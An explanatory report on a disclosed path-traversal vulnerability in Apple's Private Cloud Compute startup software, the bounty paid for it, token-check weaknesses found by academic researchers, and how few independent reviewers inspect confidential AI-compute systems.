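On 18 May 2026, Apple disclosed CVE-2026-20685, a flaw in PCC. Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, identifies the finder as Drinor Selmanaj, founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry. Selmanaj found it with Apple's Virtual Research Environment (VRE), which runs PCC software on a Mac.

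The flaw was in darwin-init, the program that downloads and installs a node's software at startup. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the program did not properly check the file names inside some of the archives it unpacked. A malicious archive could therefore place files outside its own folder. At this stage, darwin-init has full control of the node, and the services that normally restrict activity there have not yet started.

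The attacker first had to control the configuration that specifies what a node downloads. They could then leave out an archive's expected hash, so the node would not detect a substitute. The substitute also had to contain a valid software bundle, or the node would not have finished starting. An ordinary user sending prompts to PCC could not do any of this.

Selmanaj used the flaw to plant a settings file for the program that handles the node's logs. The node then sent operating data to a server that Selmanaj controlled. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the data included:

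- which app had made a request, and what kind of task it was
- identifiers for the request and for a group of devices
- the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer
- how long the node took to respond.

The article does not list the text of prompts or answers among the leaked data. Still, the app's name and the length of a prompt reveal something about what a person is doing, and Apple's source code reportedly marks some of these values as unfit for public logs. When Apple introduced PCC, it promised that its collection of metrics and error logs would not undermine privacy.

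Selmanaj demonstrated the attack only in the VRE, on a Mac the researcher controlled. Nobody has shown that it worked on a production node, where an attacker would first have had to get past Apple's other protections to supply the configuration. The public record lists no known exploitation.

Attestation would probably not have exposed the attack. Cyber Security News reports that Apple's measurements appeared to cover the approved software but not the files on the data volume, where the planted settings were. A modified node would have looked the same as a clean one. The list of approved programs would not have helped either, because the attack changed how an approved program behaved without adding a new one. A full restart makes the data volume unreadable, so an attacker would presumably have had to plant the file again after each one.

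Apple's description of the flaw is much shorter than Sentry's. In the public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), Apple says that an attacker in a privileged network position "may be able to leak sensitive information" and that it fixed the problem in release 5E290.3 by improving validation. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's severity 6.5 out of 10 (medium). Sentry's claim that the flaw compromised PCC's privacy and security guarantees is fair for the promise about logs, but the published evidence does not support it for the contents of requests.

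The record lists all releases before 5E290.3 as affected. If that is right, Apple's nodes had the flaw during at least part of the period for which EY found its controls effective. The two findings are compatible because EY examined how Apple prepares hardware and issues certificates and did not search the software for programming errors.

Software can therefore be in the public log, match its attested measurements and still contain a serious flaw. Apple's decision to publish the software helped Selmanaj find this one, because it let an outsider run the real program in the VRE and read parts of its source, including an empty function that should have checked the configuration.

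### What the bounty pays for

The $150,000 award matches the maximum in one of Apple's published categories, which OODA Loop describes as access to sensitive user information from a privileged network position. Apple offers up to $250,000 for a remote attack that extracts users' data or prompts. It also considers reports outside the published categories and sets the amount according to the quality of the report, the proof and the effect on users.

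Bug bounties can attract skilled researchers who would otherwise work on something else, but they pay only for flaws. A researcher who spends three months on a new PCC release and finds nothing gets no money, although users would benefit from knowing that someone had looked. Researchers also have little reason to recheck a component that others have already searched. A bounty programme therefore can't assure users that anyone has examined a particular release.

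The VRE also can't reveal everything about the live service. Dittmar and colleagues sent Apple's servers more than 40,000 requests and experimented with the tokens that authorise them. Apple's published source code checks the signature on a device's long-lived token, but the live service still answered when the researchers replaced that signature with zeros, so the check was apparently switched off. They could also use some "one-time" tokens two to five times.

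These faults did not give anyone access without a valid one-time token, so they would mainly weaken limits on use of the service. A separate design choice matters more for privacy. Dittmar and colleagues found that an extra value stored with each one-time token can link it to the device's long-lived token, and so link several requests from the same device. Only the node that processes a request should receive everything needed to make the link. The researchers reported all their findings to Apple before publication. According to their conference slides, Apple clarified its documentation but left the protocol and the checks unchanged.

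### How many people inspect the releases

There appears to be no public count of the people who inspect these systems, but published work gives a rough minimum. The three commissioned reviews name 20 people, five of whom worked on both Google's and Meta's systems. The two reviews of Private Processing, which handles private WhatsApp messages, took about 175 person-days, less than one person's working year. For PCC, the academic study has five authors, and Selmanaj's discovery adds one more person.

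The true number is certainly higher. AppleInsider reported that Apple gave outside auditors and some researchers early access to its tools before opening them to everyone in October 2024. People who find nothing rarely publish, and companies may fix reported flaws without naming the finder. But downloading the VRE or testing it briefly doesn't count as a review, even if hundreds of people have done so. In May 2026, Dittmar and colleagues still knew of no deep research on Apple Intelligence and PCC together by anyone except Apple.

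Outsiders have even less to examine elsewhere. Gu and colleagues could not assess the main path for prompts on NVIDIA's GPUs because the software is closed. Google said in November 2025 that it would extend its bug bounty to Private AI Compute and make more of its code and binaries available for inspection. Meta was already planning a bounty for Private Processing during its audit, but Hess and colleagues advised the company to give researchers better tools as well, so that anyone could download a CVM release, run it on a public cloud and compare its measurements with the log.

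They also asked Meta to set a maximum delay between logging a release and publishing its files. If Meta had to keep a security fix secret past that limit, an independent reviewer could examine the changes and publish a signed result. This would give users some outside assurance about software the public can't yet read.
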